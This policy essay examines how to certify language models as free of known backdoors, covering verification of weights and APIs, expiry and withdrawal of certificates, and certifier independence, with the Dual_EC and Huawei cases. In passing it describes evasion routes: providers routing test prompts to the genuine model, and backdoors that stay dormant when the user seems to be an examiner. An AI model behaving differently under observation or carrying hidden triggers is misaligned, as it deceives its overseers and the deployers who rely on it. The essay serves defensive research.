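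**Merging** combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model, for instance by adding together their changes to the base model's weights. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), merging can strengthen or weaken a backdoor, so even a merger of two certified models should count as a new model. For example, if a certificate covers only triggers that work at least 80% of the time, a model with a trigger that works 50% of the time could still deserve its certificate, but the same trigger might work more often after merging.

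**A new runtime** usually changes the output slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared self-hosted copies of two open models with several online services on 100 queries. The outputs never matched exactly, even though each model always chose its most likely next token. A certifier therefore can't require identical answers after an update, but it can check that the output probabilities stay within the range it has seen in honest updates.

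This check can't rule out a backdoor inserted by a compiler, as in *ImpNet*, because the answers would differ only on triggered inputs. The certificate should remain valid after an update only if the new software has the expected hash and comes from a source the certifier has approved. After a change of compiler or chip type, the certifier should examine the compiled model again.

Adding instructions or tools doesn't change the weights, so the finding about the weights still holds. But instructions can contain their own trigger, such as an order to recommend one company's pension whenever a customer mentions retirement. An examiner can look for these by reading the instructions, which is much easier than searching the weights.

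Tools make it harder to define what a certificate covers, because a model that can browse the web may encounter triggers that outsiders have put on web pages, and a model with access to a terminal can carry out a harmful command instead of only writing it. If the certifier tested the model without tools, the certificate should say so, and a deployer who adds a terminal should have the whole application tested for backdoors that act through the terminal.

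### Checking downloaded weights

A deployer who downloads a model can check its hash against the certificate, but also needs to know that the certificate is genuine. A digital signature lets the deployer check this. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed files haven't changed since.

The Open Source Security Foundation provides free software for signing models of any format and size. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025. To verify a model, the deployer supplies the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. The software also accepts self-signed certificates, but anyone can make one in any name, so the deployer would have to get the signer's public key from a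 source they already trust.

A developer's signature can be valid even if the model has a backdoor. The certifier therefore needs to sign a separate statement containing the model's hashes, the version of the attack list, the error rates and the expiry date. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry AI security coalition CoSAI, discusses building towards tamper-proof records of this kind of information. The deployer's software should check both signatures each time it loads the model, since somebody could replace the files after the download.

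### Checking a model served over the internet

Many deployers never receive the weights. They send requests to a provider's programming interface (API) and have to trust that the named model produced the answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 models checked at three resellers, 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time through Google's own service and about 37% of the time through the resellers. The paper adds that a reseller could pass the test one week and switch models the next.

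Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both. For any two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, $k(y,y')$ counts the positions at which they have the same token. If $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ is the API, the difference between them is

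$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at six positions on average, two answers from the API also agree at six, and an answer from each agree at four. The difference is $6 + 6 - 2 \times 4 = 4$. To check whether this could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the API is serving something else.

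The power of such a test is the share of real differences it detects. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the median power was 77.4%. The test detected fine-tuning of only 42 steps more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 differed from the published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar.

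#### Where the tests fail

A provider can make a substituted model harder to detect by using it for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. For a smaller model, the test's power was below 20% even when all the answers came from the compressed version.

Honest providers also choose different settings, and a test that tolerates these differences is less likely to detect a dishonest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The test first corrects for settings that make all the answers more or less surprising, then counts the answers that still stand out. In simulated audits of 200 requests to a provider that replaced 10% of answers, the test detected the replacement at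 least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. For each of 26 honest services, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits.

Under the same conditions, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and of the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing. These figures come from *API-TAIL*, which proposes a rival method. That method never detected a 10% replacement, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform with default settings.

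Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token of output, and watch for shifts in these probabilities. In laboratory tests this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and they estimate that it would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's rates. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed or explained any of them, so some may be false alarms or harmless changes to the machines. Only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned the necessary probabilities.

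All of these tests are better at detecting a cheaper model swapped in for the original than a backdoored copy, because a good backdoor leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged. A crudely planted backdoor might still be noticeable, since fine-tuning tends to affect unrelated answers too. Adapter training is harder to detect. In one of Chauvin and colleagues' models, a single step of it changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

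A dishonest provider could also evade the test. Wu and colleagues point out that a provider who recognises test prompts can send them to the genuine model and all other prompts to a different one. A provider could similarly send only requests containing the trigger to a backdoored copy, and no test without the trigger would reveal it.

For services where a backdoor could do serious harm, the deployer should ask for hardware attestation of both the training and the model that answers requests. Cai and colleagues found that a protected GPU serving 64 requests at once lost under 3% of its total output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof that ties each answer to weights, number formats and hidden prompts that the provider committed to in advance. Hardware attestation and this proof both require the provider's cooperation.

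### Expiry, re-examination and withdrawal

A certificate should expire even if nobody has changed the model, because the evidence about the model becomes dated as attackers invent new backdoors and researchers find faults in old detectors.

The EU AI Act sets rules for certificates on high-risk AI systems, although these certificates cover the Act's requirements and not backdoors specifically. Under *Article 44* of the Act (European Commission), a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, and at most four years for a separate list of high-risk uses. The certifier can extend it after a new assessment. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the certifier must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The certifier must give reasons for its decision, which must be open to appeal.

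Four or five years is too long for a backdoor certificate unless the certifier re-examines the model in between. Five years ago the attack list would have included very few attacks on language models. One year is probably a more sensible limit, with earlier re-examination when the list grows.

Website certificates last for much shorter periods. A web security certificate confirms that an encrypted connection leads to the named site. Its issuer can revoke it early, for instance if someone steals the site's private key, and report the revocation in a published list or in response to status queries. But many browsers have accepted certificates when the status check got no answer, so revocation has been unreliable. This is partly why the industry has been shortening the maximum lifetime, which dropped to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 days in 2029.

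Renewing a web certificate takes seconds because software can automatically check that the applicant controls the site. A backdoor examination may take weeks, so repeating it every 47 days would be impractical. The certifier could instead sign a short weekly statement that the certificate is still valid, and the deployer's software could refuse to load a model without a recent statement. A hospital might need a grace period so that a fault in the certifier's server doesn't shut down its scanners.

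When the list gains a new backdoor family, existing certificates remain accurate because they cite the older version. The certifier should still mark them "not yet tested against the new family" and set a deadline for the test. Once the certifier has measured its miss rate on the new family, it can test stored copies of the certified models without waiting for the developers.

Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If each of ten new families needs a test that wrongly rejects 5% of clean models, and the errors are independent, about 40% of clean models will fail at least one. After an alarm, the certifier should therefore suspend the certificate and run a follow-up test before deciding whether to withdraw it. It should withdraw the certificate once it confirms a backdoor, or finds that the original pass came from a faulty test and that the model can't pass a sound one.

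The certifier also needs to tell deployers when a certificate lapses. Certifiers under the AI Act must tell one another which certificates they have suspended or withdrawn, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*. A certifier that loses its own designation must inform the providers concerned within ten days, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*. For backdoors, telling only the provider is risky, because a dishonest provider has reason not to pass the message on. Deployers should be able to register for notices directly, and the certifier should publish the status of every certificate by hash.

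### From January to September

Suppose that in January a certifier approves a language model for one year, based on version 1 of the attack list. In March, a bank fine-tunes the model on its own letters and submits the fine-tuned model for examination. In June, version 2 of the list adds a new family of attacks, and the certifier gives itself until September to test for it.

| Month | Original model | Bank's version |
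|---|---|---|
| January | Certified against version 1 | Doesn't exist yet |
| March | Still certified | Not certified |
| April | Still certified | Certified against version 1, after comparison with the original |
| June | Certified against version 1, not yet tested for the new family | Same |
| September | Passes and gets a certificate for version 2 | Raises an alarm, so the certifier suspends the certificate |

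Between March and April, the bank should keep using the original model, which is still certified. In June, the certifier fine-tunes backdoors from the new family into 59 copies of the original model. If its test catches all of them, that is enough to bound the miss rate at 5%. In September, the certifier notifies the bank on the day of the alarm. The bank can return to the original model while the certifier investigates whether the fine-tuning data contained a trigger.

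If the bank had never submitted its version, the certifier wouldn't have known it existed. In September the bank would have received the good news about the original model and might well have assumed the news applied to its own version.

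## What makes a certifier independent

The bank in this example can't repeat the certifier's examination. It has to trust that the certifier did the work and reported the result honestly, and it has more reason to do so if nobody can influence the verdict except by changing the model. A certifier can lose its independence in five main ways:

- The developer pays the certifier.
- The developer chooses the certifier, and can choose a different one next time.
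- The developer decides what the certifier may examine, for how long, and what it may publish.
- A government tells the certifier to overlook something.
- The certifier relies on other people's data, hardware or methods and can't tell when they are faulty.

A certifier can avoid some of these problems and still have others. A laboratory funded by donations needs no fees from developers, but if it tests models on a developer's servers, the developer can cut off its access after an unwelcome report. A government laboratory may have a legal right of access, but the government's intelligence service may want a backdoor. Even if everybody is honest, a certifier that gets all its detectors and test models from one company will probably miss the backdoors the company overlooked, just as reference models trained on shared data can share a backdoor.

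### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays a certifier comes from an experiment on industrial pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

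Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, picked at random, got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
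3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, but near the end of the second year the colleges re-checked a sample of them too. For dust in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) and only 7% above it. The re-checks put 19% just below the limit and 59% above. Under the new system, auditors put 39% of plants just below the limit, which was much closer to the re-check figure of 14% but still far above it.

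Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change didn't come from using more honest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

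The researchers tested the four parts together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, a plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor. Re-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings auditors work. Random assignment isn't enough either if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Under the old system, plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind in the study) cost about 40,000. Many auditors had presumably been inventing some of their readings.

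### Re-checking a search for backdoors

The re-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney. Re-checking a certified model is less conclusive, because if a second laboratory also finds no backdoor, both may have missed one.

A second laboratory can rerun the first one's tests with the recorded software and random seeds and compare the scores. This would expose a laboratory that skipped a slow test or made up a result, which is the closest equivalent to the fraud in Gujarat. To find out whether the tests detect backdoors reliably, a coordinator needs to try them on models whose status it knows and the laboratories don't.

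Tying a laboratory's fee to its results on hidden models is less reliable than it was for pollution readings, because each laboratory gets so few hidden models. Suppose each gets 20 backdoored models a year. A laboratory that misses 10% of such models on average has a 32% chance of missing three or more, while one that misses 20% has a 21% chance of missing two or fewer. The worse laboratory could therefore earn the higher fee. The coordinator should base the fee on several years of results. It should also include clean models among the hidden ones, or a laboratory could earn the top fee by rejecting every model.

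Random assignment also needs some form of compulsion. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. A developer that dislikes its assigned certifier can go without a certificate, unless the law or its customers require one.

Deployers can compare a certifier's price with the cost of the computation its protocol requires. If the price is lower, the certifier probably isn't following the protocol. This check comes from Gujarat and requires no new institution.

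### Rating agencies and the freedom to choose

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages and other debts usually paid the agencies to grade the bundles, and could go to another agency if they expected a better grade there. Many bundles with top grades later lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect misleading credit ratings with the rating agencies' commercial interests. Griffin and Tang studied debt bundles rated by a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings assessed the bundles more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the size of the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by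 the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, so other explanations are possible. For example, a monitoring team may have newer information. Investors who already own a bond lose money when an agency downgrades it, so an agency they pay isn't neutral either. The agencies' statistical models also underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide, and an agency with no conflict of interest could have made the same mistake.

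Defenders of the system argued that agencies wouldn't risk their reputation for accuracy. This argument is reasonable if the people who rely on the grades also choose who issues them. But in Gujarat the plants chose their auditors, so an auditor could gain from being known as lenient.

Certification becomes less reliable when developers can shop around for a certifier, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier misses 10% of backdoored models, and their errors are independent. A developer who applies to three of them and discloses only a pass would get a backdoored model certified 27% of the time. Certifiers could prevent this by publishing every application, including failed and withdrawn ones. Each published record would need the developer's name as well as the model's hash, since changing a single weight changes the hash.

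Certifiers should also collect the whole fee before they start. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. Other US reforms added oversight and restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, but clients could still choose their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

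### A laboratory owned by the vendor

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) belonged to the company whose products it examined. It opened in England in 2010 under an agreement between Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in national networks. From 2014 an official board supervised the centre. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes the arrangement:

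| Part of independence | Arrangement at the centre |
|---|---|
| Payment | Huawei, through a yearly budget agreed with the centre |
| Choice | The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, approved the programme of products to examine |
| Access and publication | Huawei supplied the code and equipment, and the board reported on the work every year |
| State direction | The head of the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy |
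| Technical independence | The centre had its own specialists and developed its own tools, but depended on Huawei to show how the software was built |

Huawei paid for the centre, but in 2018 the centre's 38 staff still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators after completing 39 product evaluations, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were basic faults, such as default passwords and memory errors. The board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board had judged the centre's work sufficient to assure the government that the risks were under control.

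The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. An attacker could exploit them whatever their origin, as with a natural trojan.

#### Source code that didn't match the product

The centre read Huawei's source code but for years couldn't show that British networks were running the same code. To show this, it needed to compile the source itself and get a program equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers gave different output from the same input. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

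By the end of 2018, Huawei had supplied four products for this comparison, and the centre was still validating them. In 2020, ten years after the centre opened, Huawei met the requirement for eight product builds and promised to meet it from that December for all official releases of network products sold in Britain.

A hash is enough to confirm that a model's deployed weights match the ones examined, but linking those weights to the training data and code takes preparation before training begins. The Huawei case is a good reason to demand that preparation at the start, while the developer still wants the certificate.

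#### The audit of the centre's independence

The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could operate without interference from Huawei's headquarters. It reported one low-priority finding for 2018 and four observations for 2020. Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing had expired on 20 December without an immediate replacement. Huawei had also delivered six of nine hardware requests late. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries hadn't affected the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter, outside the four observations, that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

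By agreement with the board, the auditors did not assess whether the overall arrangement was appropriate, whether the staff were competent or whether the tests were good. A deployer who reads that a certifier has passed an independence audit should therefore ask what the audit covered.

The centre's record suggests that a vendor's funding compromises a certifier's independence less if somebody else chooses the work and publishes the results. But this is a single case, and the British government had unusual bargaining power because it could keep Huawei out of the country's networks. The arrangement also offered little reassurance to anyone worried about British surveillance, although nothing in the reports suggests that GCHQ misused its position.

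### A suspected state backdoor in an official standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is an algorithm for generating random numbers, which encryption software uses to make secret keys. It was part of an official US standard, and government-approved products contained it. It probably had a backdoor designed by the National Security Agency (NSA).

The algorithm uses two public points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. It keeps a secret number $s_i$. At each step it outputs $r_i$ and computes the next secret number:

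$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P),$$

where $x$ means the first coordinate of a point. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. From an output $r_i$, this person can reconstruct the point $s_i Q$ and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(s_i Q) = s_i (dQ) = s_i P.$$

The first coordinate of $s_i P$ is the next secret number, which determines all later output. The software discards 16 bits of each output, but the attacker can recover them in at most 65,536 guesses. The attack requires $d$, which is infeasible to work out from the two points.

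The NSA supplied the points, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether it kept $d$. Researchers therefore tested the attack by replacing the points in four software libraries with points whose $d$ they knew. Breaking a connection that used the weakest library took under three seconds on a small computing cluster.

#### How the backdoor got through

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the algorithm became a standard. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a colleague on the project where $Q$ came from. The colleague replied that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss that option publicly. In 2005 the standards group learned that a backdoor was possible. In 2006 academics showed that the output wasn't properly random. Discarding more of the output would have reduced this flaw and closed the backdoor, but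 NIST published the standard without the change.

Certification made things worse. NIST told users of Dual_EC how to generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but a product could get government approval only if it used the NSA's points. The approval process also didn't ensure that the algorithm ran. An approved version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, consistently failed its own self-test when configured to use Dual_EC.

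NIST kept the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm even after two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible backdoor in 2007. It did not advise against using the algorithm until 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. By then, dozens of approved commercial libraries offered the algorithm. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make it the default in one of them.

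#### Why NIST gave way

A certifier that can't do the technical work itself will find it hard to resist pressure from someone who can. NIST didn't depend on the NSA for fees, but the computer scientist Edward Felten concluded that NIST, though acting in good faith, had deferred to the NSA instead of using its own judgment. His is one of the outside reviews that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology collected in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Kelsey had written in a draft that the mathematics was beyond his competence and asked for help, including from the NSA. Another reviewer, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, recommended that NIST hire enough cryptographers and mathematicians to evaluate algorithms without the NSA.

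Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, defended the agency in 2014, saying that it wanted the points for its own use and was happy for others to choose theirs. The approval rule makes it hard to accept this as a full explanation. But Felten also credits the NSA with strengthening two earlier standards, so its advice wasn't always harmful.

According to Felten, someone at NIST said the agency had asked whether it thought an algorithm had a backdoor, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. A model certifier can ask the second question about undetectable backdoors planted through the random numbers used in training. If the developer can't show where those numbers came from, the certifier should refuse the certificate, even without a particular reason for suspicion.

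### AI evaluators in 2026

As of October 2026, outside evaluators of advanced AI models mostly test for dangerous abilities and undesirable behaviour, not backdoors, but a backdoor certifier would have to deal with the same developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how little time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine its Astra model before release but received four, and had to narrow its assessment. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A backdoor certifier with four days might have to drop its slower tests, and would then need to report the miss rate of the shortened procedure rather than that of the full one.

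An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, said in one report that access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them. Accenture, a consulting firm, has a different potential conflict. Its evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, but the two firms' business relationship also involves promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that the firms' press releases did not address this conflict.

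Working inside a developer may also affect an evaluator's judgment. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and then find it difficult to criticise the company. But he also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and embedding is one way to provide it. This conflict is less serious for a backdoor certifier, because it can do most of its work on a copy of the weights in its own laboratory and interview staff only about the training.

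Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that embedded evaluators should have the right to publish their findings. Under his proposal, the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards doubt this is enough. A certifier can reasonably agree to hide how the developer trained a model, but not the verdict, the families tested or the error rates.

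Models can also behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Krywko describes research by Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, that found small effects on average, with more cautious answers for AI company staff. Someone planting a backdoor could make it stay inactive whenever the user seems to be an examiner, so a certifier should send some of its queries through ordinary accounts.

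#### Governments as certifiers

A government agency could avoid many of these problems, since it doesn't need developers' fees and lawmakers could give it a right of access. But a government that certifies models may also want to spy through them. If foreign ministries used an assistant that leaked documents when a certain phrase appeared, it would be at least as valuable to an intelligence service as a weak random-number generator. US law directs NIST to consult other agencies, such as the NSA, on its security standards, so a certifier in the same position would need a clear right to reject their advice.

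Technical dependence on a government is harder to avoid. Much of the public evidence about backdoor detection comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency ran. There is no sign that the program deliberately left out any kind of backdoor, and outsiders can examine the published models. Still, a certifier outside the US might reasonably want to get some of its test models and attack families from another source.

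### Remedies and what they cost

Random assignment stops developers from shopping for a lenient certifier, but it also stops them from choosing the best one for their model, and detectors that do well on one kind of model often fail on another. An organiser could draw only from laboratories with measured error rates for that kind of model, but if just two laboratories qualify, the developer can still try to win over both. The developer would also have to give its weights to a laboratory it didn't choose, and that laboratory might also work for its competitors.

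Random assignment works best with a pooled fund that developers or deployers pay into. The fund has to pay enough for the work, which can make certification much more expensive. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was nearly twice the average price under the old system. If a re-check costs as much as an audit, re-checking 20% of audits brings the total to 54,000 rupees per audit, more than twice the old price. Whoever runs the fund also gains power over the certifiers, so a fund run by the largest developers would again give them power over the certifiers who check their models.

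Banning certifiers from selling other services to the developers they examine would remove conflicts like Accenture's. It could also discourage large firms from becoming certifiers, since consulting may earn them more. There may be few replacements, because developers also want people who can search a model for backdoors. Requiring a certifier's staff to wait before joining a developer they examined would reduce conflicts from personal ties, but would make it harder for certifiers to recruit.

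Lawmakers could also forbid a certifying agency to consult an intelligence agency. In 2014 Representative Alan Grayson proposed barring the use of defence funds for consultation between the NSA and NIST, which the campaign group Access Now said would make the two effectively independent. But such a ban would also deprive the certifier of useful advice, such as the NSA's improvements to earlier standards. NIST's outside reviewers preferred to let NIST take advice as long as it could evaluate and reject it. This is probably the better rule for backdoor certification too, provided that the agency publishes the advice it receives.

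Certifiers in rival countries offer the most protection against a state backdoor, since each government would want to expose the other's. But they have to do their own technical work. The international standards body ISO has many member countries, but it also adopted Dual_EC after they relied on a text from one of them. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted had already approved a draft standard on random numbers that didn't include Dual_EC. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included the algorithm, and Bernstein and colleagues report that ISO accepted it.

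Using several certifiers also puts a greater burden on honest developers. If a model has to pass three certifiers that each wrongly reject 5% of clean models, and their errors are independent, about 14% of clean models will fail. A developer would also have to let a rival country's laboratory examine its weights. The laboratory could copy them, or find a weakness and keep it secret for its own government to use.

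A foreign certifier could reduce that risk by submitting its detector in a container, as research teams did in TrojAI's tests. The detector would run on a machine in the developer's country, and the certifier would get back only a score. The certifier would need hardware attestation to confirm that the machine had tested the right model, and the hardware would have to keep the detector secret so that the developer couldn't adapt a backdoor to evade it. Both countries would then have to trust the hardware's maker, which is itself under some government's control.

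## Who could run the certification

Four kinds of organisation could certify models as free of known backdoors:

- a government laboratory;
- accredited private laboratories whose results the state validates, as the United States and Canada do for encryption products;
- notified bodies, which are private organisations that certify products under EU law;
- private verifiers that hold a government licence and compete for developers' business.

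All four exist or have a law behind them, but for other purposes. The table shows how each would probably handle backdoor certificates.

| Question | Government laboratory | Private laboratories with state validation | Notified bodies | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the list of attacks? | The laboratory or its ministry | The state validator | Standards bodies, under general rules in the law | Each verifier, to meet a goal set by the government |
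| Who trains the reference models? | The laboratory | Each private laboratory, or the state for all of them | The notified body or a contractor | Each verifier |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The developer, through the laboratory's price and a state fee | The developer | The developer |
| Who can withdraw a certificate? | The laboratory | The state | The notified body | The verifier (the government can withdraw the verifier's licence) |
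| What access does the law give? | None in the US, where reviews are voluntary | Whatever the developer must submit to be validated | Training data, and weights as a last resort | None in California, where the contract decides |

The last row matters a great deal, because access decides which tests a certifier can run.

The US government already examines some models before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies spend up to a month vetting the most advanced AI systems for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential. A confidential standard couldn't support a backdoor certificate, because deployers need to know which attacks the certificate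 covers.

A month is enough time to run most detectors, but training reference models might take longer. Within a month, the government would need about 390 chips running continuously to train 20 language models with 13 billion weights, and about 120,000 to train 20 models with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text.

### How the US and Canada validate encryption

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that does the encryption, such as a chip in a storage drive or a software library. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules, so vendors who want to sell to them have little choice but to apply. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. (This is also the programme that approved products containing Dual_EC.)

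NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps:

1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents. The laboratory tests the module against published requirements.
2. The laboratory sends its results to the state validators with a signed letter recommending validation. NIST charges a fee for some types of submission.
3. The validators do a quick first review and return any comments, which the laboratory deals with before resubmitting.
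4. The submission waits until reviewers are free.
5. The reviewers examine the documents and send the laboratory a single set of comments.
6. The laboratory answers the comments and does more testing if necessary.
7. After a final review, the validators assign a certificate number and publish the validation.

In one arrangement, a laboratory does the testing and the state reviews the paperwork. This works reasonably well for encryption, where a reviewer can compare a module's design and test results with detailed requirements. It would work less well for backdoors, where the state would also have to test the laboratories on hidden models.

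#### The queue

The programme has had long delays. It began accepting modules under its current standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but had validated only 19 by early 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. That February, the validators decided to give provisional validations to modules submitted before 2024. Jason Lawlor (2025) of the testing company Lightship Security said that this didn't shorten the process much. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process, and by his estimate the programme had about 15 staff. It issued a total of seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

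ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the wait before review at close to two years. It estimated that the full process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000, including consultant and laboratory fees.

The wait has since become much shorter. The validators planned to review some simpler modules less fully, with the aim of having no queue by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 182 modules on 24 November 2026. It gives the status of 174 of them:

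| Status | Modules |
|---|---|
| Under review | 72 |
| Laboratory dealing with comments | 65 |
| Validators considering the laboratory's answers | 20 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 12 |
| Final review | 3 |
| Waiting for payment | 2 |

Only 12 of the 174 modules were waiting for a reviewer, although four of those had waited 11 months or more. More than a third were back with their laboratories, so hiring more reviewers would speed up only part of the process. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* (2026) describes how NIST, laboratories and vendors have also been working on automation.

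Validation still takes months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026, after its laboratory had finished testing, according to Aryeh Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026). Six months later, the validators were still considering the laboratory's answers to their comments.

#### Models that developers replace within months

Developers often replace large language models within months. If a developer replaces a model after six months and validation takes seven, the certificate arrives too late for most customers. The delay would matter less for a traffic-sign reader that a carmaker uses for years.

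A backdoor programme could avoid much of the delay by having the state validate each laboratory's procedure instead of every model. The state would measure each laboratory's error rates on hidden models, then allow the laboratory to issue certificates, and the state would re-check a sample of them. With ten laboratories and 20 hidden models each, the state would have to prepare 200 models a year, however many models developers submitted. However, a laboratory that became careless could issue bad certificates until the state found the problem through the hidden models or the re-checks.

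### What the law asks for

None of the laws and agreements discussed here requires a backdoor test. The EU AI Act comes closest. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) or of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

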